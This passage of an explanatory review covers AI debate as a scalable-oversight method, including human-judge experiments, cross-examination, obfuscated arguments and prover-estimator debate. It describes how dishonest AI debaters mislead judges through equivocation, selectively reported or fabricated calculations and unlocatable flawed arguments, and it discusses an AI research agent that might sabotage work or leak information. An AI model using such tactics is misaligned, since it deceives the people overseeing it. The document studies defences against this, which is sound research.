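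Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested belief bias more directly in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From a pool of 650 people they chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge rated factual claims as true or false before and after a debate or a consultancy session. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct in about half the sessions. Each method had 448 sessions.

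| Judges' prior views | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate. But consultancy also helped sceptical judges, and the 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy between the two methods could be due to chance. A conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4–10% for debate.

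Debate seems to have worked mainly by keeping correct judges from changing their minds. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Among judges who began with strong confidence in a wrong answer, debate corrected only a third and consultancy corrected 41.9%, though this difference too could be due to chance. So Rahman and colleagues give good evidence that an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser, but much weaker evidence that debate overcomes firmly held false beliefs.

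How well debate performs also depends on what it is compared with. It looks good next to a consultant that is wrong half the time, because every debate has one side arguing for the truth. Ordinary AI assistants are usually right more often than that. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore uses a harder comparison, open consultancy, in which the AI is free to argue for the answer it finds most likely. In two experiments, simple ways of helping human judges gave no overall advantage. The paper adds that its authors knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

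This is a serious objection to claims that debate already improves on an ordinary assistant. It is less damaging to the original proposal, which has to work for systems that may not be trying to tell the truth, because open consultancy offers little protection against such systems. However, a 2026 conference version of *Confirmation bias* also questions some earlier successes of simpler methods. It reanalyses them and finds that the judges had probably contributed knowledge that the models lacked. People will have less of this advantage as models improve.

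Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 people. Most participants judged a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Neither had a hidden text to quote from, so their advantage over the judge came from the model's existing knowledge and skill at arguing.

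Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. About half of the gain from debate only brought judges up to the 50% they would have averaged by guessing between the two answers. Their final accuracy would still be too low to rely on for an important decision.

Two of the remedies from 2018 did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confident verdicts were also more reliable on their own. Across the ordinary and group debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those from judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But developers who relied only on those verdicts would have to discard more than 70% of the total. Letting judges discuss the debate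 with each other did not improve accuracy further.

The same researchers tried AI models as judges, which bears on Irving's bootstrapping problem. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The results show that developers can't assume a capable model will judge debates well. They don't rule out a good judge model, because nobody had trained these models to predict human verdicts.

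### Errors that many judges share

Developers can average out judges' random mistakes over many debates. Mistakes that most people make are more dangerous, because training rewards debaters for relying on them. In 2025, Irving's group at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took up this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

The post assumes that people answer at most a small share, ε (epsilon), of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions, no larger than the share ε, and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. Alice wins only if her argument still works after these changes. If ε is 1%, her argument has to work even if people are wrong about any 1% of questions.

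This rule has two problems. People may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards strange questions on which people are wrong far more often. A reader of the post pointed out that the questions relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob can choose which answers to replace after he hears the topic, he may be able to replace every answer that matters, in which case Alice loses even when she is right.

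It is also unclear how to measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply to the post suggested giving some questions to larger teams of experts with more time and comparing the answers. It also suggested raising ε until the system stopped being useful, then lowering it a little. The reply admitted that this second option, which bases the safety margin on how high ε can go while the system stays useful, "isn't amazing". UK AISI still lists problems inspired by Irving and Askell's article among its research priorities.

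### Debaters far abler than the judge

In their experiments, Rahman's and Carro's teams told existing models which side to argue. They did not train the models over many games to win against human judges, so the dishonest debaters may have been far less persuasive than they could be. The 2018 claim is about optimal play, and training might enable a dishonest debater to fool judges who would otherwise detect its lies.

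The experiments also need questions with known answers, which limits how far ahead of the judge the debaters can be. Hiding a text from the judge creates a large gap in knowledge, but the judge can understand a passage as soon as a debater quotes it. With a much more intelligent debater, the judge might see all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

The limited evidence on larger skill gaps is discouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often at a given skill gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

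Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. In their experiment, debate helped human judges but not Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close in ability to the debaters, or the much weaker open models. They call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly and people differ from AI models in many other ways. If it is correct, human judges could benefit from debates between today's models but lose that benefit as the debaters improve.

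## Can a debater win by shifting the meaning of words?

A debater can mislead even a careful judge through equivocation, which means using a word in one sense and later in another within the same argument. When the opponent challenges a statement, the debater defends it using a sense in which it is true, so the judge never catches a plain lie.

The problem arises only in ordinary language. A Go player can't place a stone and later claim to have meant a different position. OpenAI described each pixel in the digit experiment as a stand-in for a point in a natural-language discussion, but a sentence can have several meanings, while a pixel has only one position and colour.

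Howe and Yampolskiy, in *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems*, argue that ambiguity is so common in language that nobody can avoid it, and that AI systems may use it to fool people. If they are right, no rule can make debaters speak unambiguously. A rule can at most expose a debater who changes a word's meaning partway through the debate.

### One word with two meanings

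Suppose a patient asks whether to take a new cold medicine. In trials, it shortened colds by half a day compared with a dummy pill, but it is expensive and often causes nausea. Both debaters know this. Alice recommends the medicine and Bob advises against it.

Alice says that the treatment is effective and that effective treatments are worth taking. Bob replies that it isn't effective, because half a day is too little to justify the cost and the nausea. Alice answers that it did better than a placebo, and that this is what "effective" means.

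After this answer, Bob loses the judge's support. Alice's claim is true in the sense she has just given it, and the judge can check it by looking up the trials, so Bob seems to have denied a fact. When Alice repeats that effective treatments are worth taking, the judge accepts her conclusion.

Bob does no better if he attacks the other half of her argument. If he says that an effective treatment may not be worth taking, Alice replies that by "effective" she means that the benefits outweigh the cost and side effects. In that sense, an effective treatment is obviously worth taking.

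| What "effective" means | "The treatment is effective" | "Effective treatments are worth taking" |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a placebo | True | Not always true |
| Worth the cost and side effects | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both claims true, but Alice only has to defend the claim that Bob attacks. The 2018 rules help her because the debate follows one disputed point to its end. The judge would have to compare the two claims to notice the switch, but stops thinking about the one Bob didn't attack.

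### Irving's early answer

In his March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving said that an honest debater should keep pressing a lying opponent for more concrete statements until the judge can check one. He was talking about lies in general, but his answer also applies to equivocation.

His example was OpenAI's debate about quantum computing. The debaters argued over whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The judge had some relevant background but did not know the field.

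Irving imagined a liar who defines NP as the problems that fast randomised computers can solve. The opponent points to the definition on Wikipedia and the judge reads it, which ends the debate. A more careful liar defines NP correctly but claims that quantum computers can solve everything in it. The opponent asks for an algorithm. If the liar replies that there may be one somewhere, the judge will probably not be convinced. If the liar invents one, the opponent can follow its details down to simple algebra, which the judge can check by hand or with mathematical software.

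Looking up a definition works for NP because computer scientists agree on what it means, but it doesn't help much with "effective", since a dictionary may support both of Alice's meanings. A better defence is for Bob to ask for concrete statements, such as how much benefit Alice is claiming and for whom. This works only if Alice answers directly or the judge notices when she doesn't.

Later in 2019, Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They argued that even a very simple version captures a debater's incentives to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing. A debater who keeps changing what a word means can do both. The OpenAI team encountered this tactic in its own debates between people.

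### Debates between people at OpenAI

Barnes and her co-authors wanted to know whether people who don't understand a subject can get honest answers from people who do. *Writeup* compares the problem to paying a physicist based on how good an answer looks to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

At first, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge the transcripts. It would then compare their verdicts with the answers workers gave with no help and the answers they gave after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

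The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers hurried through the task. But even smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably identify the honest side.

The researchers then set a stricter target of judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. Most of the later questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

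Dishonest debaters were harder to pin down than Irving's example suggests. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or called them too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density varied throughout the ice. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question, which gained time and changed the subject.

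Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were still unanswered. The debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their best points instead of narrowing down their disagreement.

A dishonest debater could also control how everyone thought about the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack this argument than when it made its own.

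### Rounds about a single claim

To stop debaters from wandering off, the team replaced free discussion with structured rounds.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It contains two to four claims in support of their position, and the whole must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater accepts or disputes the other's objections. An accepted objection becomes part of the argument.
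4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no disputes remain, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Both debaters write at the same time and must make a positive case, so neither can gain control just by speaking first. The team had not decided who should choose the objection for the next round, so it let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder.

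In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes explained why the judge shouldn't choose the next topic. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to follow up, but the physicists know. So the rules can let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next topic.

An honest debater who gives up points to choose where the debate goes eventually reaches a real flaw and wins the points back, while a dishonest debater keeps losing points without finding one. Without this penalty, a losing debater could steer every debate towards some pointless question and force a draw.

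These rounds made it harder to avoid the subject but created more room for ambiguity. A claim often gets its meaning from the argument around it, and the judge of the last round sees the claim mostly without that argument. A debater with 250 characters, about 40 words, has little space to explain what the claim means.

The team encountered this problem in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does push aside more water, but the air bubble no longer pushes aside any, so the total stays the same and nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the tub would overflow if it pushed aside more water, but it doesn't.

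As with the cold medicine, the dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning protected the claim under attack. The honest debater could try to explain that the opponent had used one meaning to reach the conclusion and was now defending another. This sometimes worked, but not reliably. The researchers expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

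The team compared shifting the meaning of words to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, claims to have meant a more modest one. The judge can't penalise every ambiguous statement, because honest debaters make them too. When a phrase has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends. But the team found several reasonable readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg", and explaining one may introduce other words that need explaining.

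### Cross-examination

Barnes first thought of having debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because nobody can list an answer to everything a hostile opponent might ask. The solution came from a conversation between Christiano and Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar idea in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

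This became the rule that the team called cross-examination.

1. When Alice makes a statement, the system that runs the debate saves a copy of her.
2. Later, Bob picks that statement and writes a question about it, up to 200 characters long.
3. The saved copy answers, also within 200 characters, without seeing anything that either debater has written since.
4. Bob can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge in place of an argument.

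The copies cannot communicate with each other, and their answers settle what the original statement meant. Barnes told Filan that a debater's statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it.

In the medicine debate, Bob asks an earlier copy of Alice whether "effective" means better than a placebo or worth the cost and side effects. The current Alice would benefit from seeing which claim Bob attacks before she answers. The copy can't tell which one he will attack, because he can ask the same question in either case. Bob chooses his next move after the copy answers.

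- If the copy says "better than a placebo", Bob accepts that the treatment is effective in this sense. He then attacks the claim that every such treatment is worth taking.
- If the copy says "worth the cost and side effects", Bob attacks the claim that the treatment is effective, because patients gain only half a day and often feel sick.
- If the copies disagree, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.
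- If the copies refuse to choose, Bob rephrases the question to meet their complaint. If they still refuse, he quotes the refusal when Alice tries to base her conclusion on the word.

Answering at random would not protect Alice. If each of ten copies chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin, the chance of them all agreeing would be 1 in 512.

*Writeup* includes an example with a definite answer. A dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts 5 twice. Under cross-examination, the debater says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the second count is false. If the debater had instead included 5 in both ranges, both counts would be correct, but the honest debater could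 point out that adding them doesn't give the total.

### Meanings too long to write down

In theory, cross-examination can handle meanings far too long for the judge to read. Suppose Alice gives a false result for a computation that takes about a million steps on a computer whose memory is too large to describe in full. She tells the judge roughly what the memory contained halfway through the computation.

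Many exact states of the memory may fit her description. One may follow correctly from the start of the computation, and another may lead correctly to her result, even though no single state does both. Her description is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "effective". She can mean the state that follows from the start if Bob challenges the first half of the computation, and the other if he challenges the second half.

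Now suppose Bob can ask copies of Alice from the beginning of the debate about any single bit (a 0 or a 1) in the memory at any step. If Alice has one exact history of the computation in mind, that history must contain an error, and Bob can challenge the half that contains it. They keep halving the part with the error and reach a single step after about 20 divisions, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

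One step involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If Alice changes one of those bits to hide the error, her earlier copies will usually contradict her, and Bob can repeat the question until he has a contradiction to show the judge.

This argument extends the class of problems that debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and which most computer scientists believe is larger. Like the 2018 result, it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may not know where the error is, even if they can find out exactly what an opponent meant.

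### What cross-examination assumes

Saving and questioning a copy is easy with software but impossible with people, so the OpenAI team had to approximate it. In one version, when an answer surprised the questioner, the players went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This relied on the players' good faith, because a losing player could keep going back forever.

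Another version used teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. If Alice suspected that Bob had changed his meaning, Bob's partner would read the debate only up to the disputed statement and answer the same question. Alice's partner would then try to tell the two answers apart, and her team would win if the guess was right. The researchers had not tried this version when they published the idea. A clear weakness is that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose would benefit from challenging.

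Barnes and her co-authors reported that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples. This is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than reaching their target of 90% correct verdicts would have been.

The method also needs a judge who can recognise a contradiction. "Works better than a dummy pill" and "makes a real difference to patients" may sound like the same answer to someone who doesn't know that a trial can detect a very small benefit. If an honest Alice words her answer slightly differently each time, a dishonest Bob could exploit such a judge by choosing the version that seems to conflict most with her argument.

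To make judging easier, the team told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A debater who clearly misled them should then lose, so judges did not have to weigh the two cases as a whole. They could also accept anything both debaters agreed on. The researchers argued that this assumption does no harm under optimal play if judges reliably prefer complete honesty to any dishonest strategy. But early in training, both debaters may be dishonest. If judges reward only complete honesty, a debater gains nothing by becoming slightly more honest, so training may never make it completely honest.

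The argument about long computations also requires Bob to know how Alice's copies will answer, because he can't ask about every bit. Barnes told Filan that Bob should know this because both debaters are copies of the same model and share activations, the internal values the model computes as it works. Without shared activations, starting from the same model may not be enough, since Alice could work out details of her case that Bob doesn't.

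A dishonest Alice wants all her copies to give the same answer, but she doesn't want Bob to predict it. Since Bob runs on the same model, whatever helps her copies agree may also help him predict their answer. The OpenAI team thought this game might have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither debater would want to change. The case for debate depends on what happens under optimal play, and training could become unstable if no such play exists.

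Christiano suggested in 2018 that a debater could read the other's internal states, which would be a more direct way to find out what the other means. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving pointed out that without evidence from those states, Bob could accuse Alice of thinking anything and nobody could prove him wrong. He considered the problem unsolved, partly because people may need help from a method like debate to understand an advanced system's thoughts. Cross-examination doesn't require reading those thoughts, but it relies on the answers the copies give.

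It also can't fix an ambiguous question. While preparing dishonest arguments, the OpenAI team found that several promising physics questions were underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable. If the patient asks only whether the medicine "works", Alice and Bob can each explain exactly what they mean by the word and still disagree about what the patient wanted to know, which only the patient can settle.

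### Evidence from language models

Later experiments with language models give some indirect evidence about whether training teaches debaters to confuse the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a project led by Samuel Arnesen that trained a Llama model to debate. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Of the oversight methods the project compared, only debate produced a significant improvement of this kind.

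If the model had mainly learned to win by shifting meanings, accuracy should have fallen. But these debates were about passages of text, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. These gave the judge fixed words to check, which the judge in the iceberg debate did not have. The result is therefore weaker evidence about subjects where debaters have to define their own terms.

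Barnes was fairly optimistic about answering this objection, and told Filan that the team thought it had fixed ambiguity by changing the rules. She was more pessimistic about obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain an error that neither debater can locate. The later safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs.

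## What happens when the debaters do not know the truth?

Cross-examination can force a debater to say exactly what it means, but it can't give the debater knowledge it lacks. The 2018 theory avoids this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can work out any answer and find any flaw. Real debaters will sometimes argue about a question neither can answer. At other times, one will have information the other lacks, or both will know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

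### Admitting ignorance

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected some questions to be too hard, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because the debate would take too long. They worried that debaters would give misleading answers to such questions and that nobody could tell these from true ones, so they wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission.

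In the vacation example, Alice might say that nobody can answer with confidence because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that the person finds decisive. If he says Bali is warmer, Alice can reply that Alaska has glaciers. A person who can't weigh warmth against glaciers should then accept that Alice was right to admit ignorance.

The three researchers used a small game to show when a debater can prove that the debate cannot settle a question. Alice wants a high final score and Bob wants a low one. Alice moves first, Bob moves second, and on one path Alice moves again. They debate whether the best play by both sides leads to a score of 4 or less, but the debate has room for only two moves.

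| | If Alice goes left | If Alice goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Bob ends the game at 7 or 2 | Bob ends the game at 4, or lets Alice choose 5 or 1 |
| Second version | Bob ends the game at 7 or 2 | Bob ends the game at 10, or lets Alice choose 5 or 1 |

In the first version, Bob can always hold the score to 4 or less by answering left with 2 and right with 4. This proves the claim in two moves, so Alice can't win by saying the question is too deep.

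In the second version, Alice goes right. If Bob ends the game at 10, he refutes his own claim. Otherwise he must let the game continue to a third move, which the debate is too short to include. Alice can stop there because she has shown that two moves don't settle the question. The true value is 5, since Alice would choose 5 over 1, but she doesn't have to prove this to justify her plea of ignorance.

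The same test works for longer games. Suppose a debate about a game of Go has room for 100 moves, and Alice says the game will last too long to settle. The debaters then play up to 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins in time, Alice's claim fails. To defend the claim, she has to force a long game on an opponent who wants to end it, not just point out that very long games exist. Mathematicians have constructed artificial games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves, although professional games rarely last more than 400.

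These games cover only a shortage of time, because both players can see every possible score. When the debaters lack knowledge, the judge has no such clear test and must decide whether "nobody can know this" is a fair statement or an excuse.

The judge can be too generous to debaters who plead ignorance. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. *AI safety via debate* adds that developers would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that the system was no use, but might not notice if she gave confident answers when she should have admitted ignorance. The only sign would be an objection from Bob, and he may be unable to win the debate with it.

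### Calculations that only one debater has run

Wei Dai's question about rival suppliers led another reader of the LessWrong thread to raise the problem of private information. One supplier could claim to make its product out of baby unicorns, and the other couldn't refute this because it knows nothing about its rival's factory. Two AI debaters presumably start from the same public information, but the reader pointed out that one of them can compute new information and keep it private. If the debaters have a long time to prepare, Alice can run a large calculation that Bob doesn't, then lie about the result if he has no time to check it during the debate.

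Alice might say, for example, that she simulated next month's weather in Bali 1,000 times and that a storm closed the airport in 300 of them. Bob has the same weather data, but if he spent his preparation time on passport rules, he has no figure of his own.

A debater can also mislead the judge with a correct calculation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI agent that carries out a research project in social science. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different parts of the population and then report only the most surprising one. If it tested 200 groups with no real effect, using the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten results would look significant by chance. Bob could repeat the calculation Alice reported and get the same number without learning about the 199 other tests she hid.

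Self-play offers some protection because the same model plays both sides, so neither debater should be much more capable than the other. But equally capable debaters can still have different information, since two copies of a model can run different calculations.

In the thread on *AI safety via debate*, Christiano suggested a more direct remedy, which is to let a debater read the other debater's internal states. Human debaters can't do this, but if Bob could see Alice's activations, he might learn about any subtle flaw she had put into her argument.

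*AI safety via debate* describes a setup in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, each receive the other's activations from earlier turns, so that they become more like one system arguing with itself. The training process must treat these activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise, it could adjust Alice's internal states to disrupt Bob as much as possible. This precaution prevents the training process from doing this directly, but Alice would still gain whenever Bob misread her, so she might learn to mislead him more slowly, by trial and error.

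Irving, Christiano and Amodei claimed that shared activations make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Suppose the airport closed in only 30 of Alice's simulations, but she reports 300. Bob finds the true figure in her activations, so he knows she is lying. The judge can't read activations and only hears Alice say 300 and Bob say 30. As with accusations of manipulation, the judge can't just take Bob's word, so Bob still needs an argument that the judge can check. Knowing the true result may help him find one, for instance by making it easier to choose which simulation to ask about.

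In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving said he hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, would help with this problem. Only Bob can see that Alice is lying, but if people had reliable tools for reading a network's activations, he could prove it by showing the judge what she was thinking when she gave the false figure.

Better tools would not help if Alice didn't know the truth either, because Bob can't learn where a mistake is from the activations of a debater who doesn't know herself.

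### The obfuscated arguments problem

By 2020 Barnes and her colleagues had come to see obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the error, as a major obstacle. Barnes described the problem in *Debate update*.

The post starts from the idea that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and her colleagues had hoped that debate could verify anything a model knows if there is an argument for it that people could understand, even a very long one.

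A debater can know from experience alone that a conclusion is false. An engineer who looks at plans for a perpetual motion machine knows the machine won't run, but may need days to find the mistake in the plans. If the plans are complicated enough, the engineer may never find it.

Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. Every step looks equally plausible to both debaters. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but the rules require him to challenge a particular step, so he has to guess. He has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step, agrees with Alice and gives her the win. Training on those verdicts would teach the system to produce more arguments with false steps that the debaters can't locate.

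Bob could say instead that one of the 100 steps must be false, although he doesn't know which. If the judge accepts this, Bob can defeat an honest Alice by saying the same about a sound 100-step argument. If the judge rejects it, a dishonest Alice wins. Pleading ignorance has the same problem, because the debaters can't confirm each step of a sound argument either.

Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem either, because an earlier copy of Alice can say exactly what each step means but doesn't know which step is false. Alice may not be lying in the ordinary sense, since she could sincerely believe each step when she considers it alone.

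For example, Alice might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes with about 300 digits each. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far beyond present computers. Alice's claim means that no whole number from 2 up to the number's square root divides it exactly, so she splits that range into two halves and claims that neither contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob guesses which one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 1,000 rounds they reach a single number for the judge to check. Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

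In this case Bob can avoid the problem by showing the judge the fast test. But the rules must let him make his own argument as well as attack Alice's. He also needs a short argument, which a debater who knows something only from experience may not have.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and this problem contradicts it. Alice can produce an obfuscated argument with little effort because she doesn't have to understand its flaw, but Bob has to do an enormous amount of work to refute it.

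### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theory leaves out how much work an honest debater has to do. In one example from *AI safety via debate*, Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are up to a given limit. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. They keep dividing the range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

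The judge in this debate has very little to do. Alice can make up a count without computing it, but Bob must know the correct count for every part of the range. If the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the best method known to Irving and his co-authors takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever complete.

Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this imbalance in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses far more. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the judge nor the honest debater has to do an unreasonable amount of work.

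Their guarantee applies to tasks that a debater could complete by following a procedure of manageable length, in which some steps require human judgement. Suppose that the procedure for choosing a vacation is to rate 10,000 destinations on 20 points each. A person could make any one of these 200,000 ratings but not all of them. An AI system that can predict the person's ratings could complete them all. If Alice and Bob both do so and arrive at different destinations, they must disagree on at least one rating, and the judge needs to make only the first rating on which they disagree.

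Bob can find the mistake without guessing, because he has the resources to do everything Alice should have done. The same rules would protect him against a false report of a private calculation, as long as he had time to repeat it.

Randomness makes this kind of checking harder, and *AI safety via debate* (2018) left the problem open. Suppose Alice simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. A judge who checks any single toss finds nothing suspicious, but the whole result has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. In a simulation of the economy or the weather, a dishonest debater could similarly choose random events that each look plausible but together produce the outcome the debater wants. The 2023 rules also cover systems that behave randomly.

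Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems than earlier researchers had hoped to solve with debate. If a model has learned from vast amounts of data that a drug is likely to be dangerous, there may be no procedure of manageable length that leads to the same conclusion. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, and obfuscated arguments are again a danger.

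### Why the gap matters for a safety case

The safety case sketch that Buhl and colleagues published in May 2025 makes clear how much depends on closing this gap. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent by debate and then has to defend four claims:

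- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent stays honest while the company uses it.
- The company can tolerate some wrong answers.

An agent can be good at debate without being honest, because it can win by presenting long arguments with undetectable errors. The company therefore could not use an agent's win rate to judge whether to trust its research. Buhl and colleagues treat these obfuscated arguments as a problem that researchers must solve before the safety case could convince anyone.

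Even a complete solution might not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can stay honest and on task while disclosing information it shouldn't. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is about sabotage, which honesty would largely prevent, but a company might also need to stop leaks.

### Estimating instead of searching

A month after the safety case sketch, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The debaters have different jobs, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

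1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each subclaim is.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says that it is too high, or that it is too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Li and colleagues use an example similar to this one. Alice makes a claim about statistics, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. Bob is confident that her claim is false, but he can't tell which of the 66 papers are flawed.

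Under the older rules, he would have to guess which one to pick. Now he can estimate the chance that each of the 66 is sound. If he puts that chance at 70% (an invented figure), about 46 would be sound on average, which is fewer than the 50 needed for a majority. His estimates are therefore consistent with his view that the claim is false.

Alice has to show that at least one estimate is wrong. If she knew which papers were sound, she could pick one of them and say that 70% is too low. If she knows no more than Bob, about 70% of the papers she picks will be sound, just as he estimated, and she gains nothing on average by challenging him. Even if an estimate is wrong, she can't benefit from the error unless she can locate it.

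Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent uses. But the proof assumes that Alice's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion.

The argument with 100 steps isn't stable. Its conclusion follows only if every step is true. If each step is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. If each is 99.9% likely, the chance is 90%. A difference of less than one percentage point in each estimate therefore determines whether the conclusion is probably proven, and debate couldn't settle a difference that small. So the new rules help with the 99 papers but not with a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters.

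Li and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. One is that prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average, so the trained debaters could still be dishonest on a small share of questions. This may be acceptable if a company can tolerate some wrong answers, but not if those questions include the few where a mistake would be disastrous.

The other weakness is that Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. The proof shows that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that beats it, but he might have to learn a new one whenever training changed how she argues. Li and colleagues expect this to make training less stable than it would be if one honest strategy worked against every opponent.

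### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published rules that avoid both weaknesses. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose a subclaim for the next round.

When Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, Bob can choose one of the 66 at random. If her main claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If he repeats this ten times, he has about a 94% chance of finding at least one.

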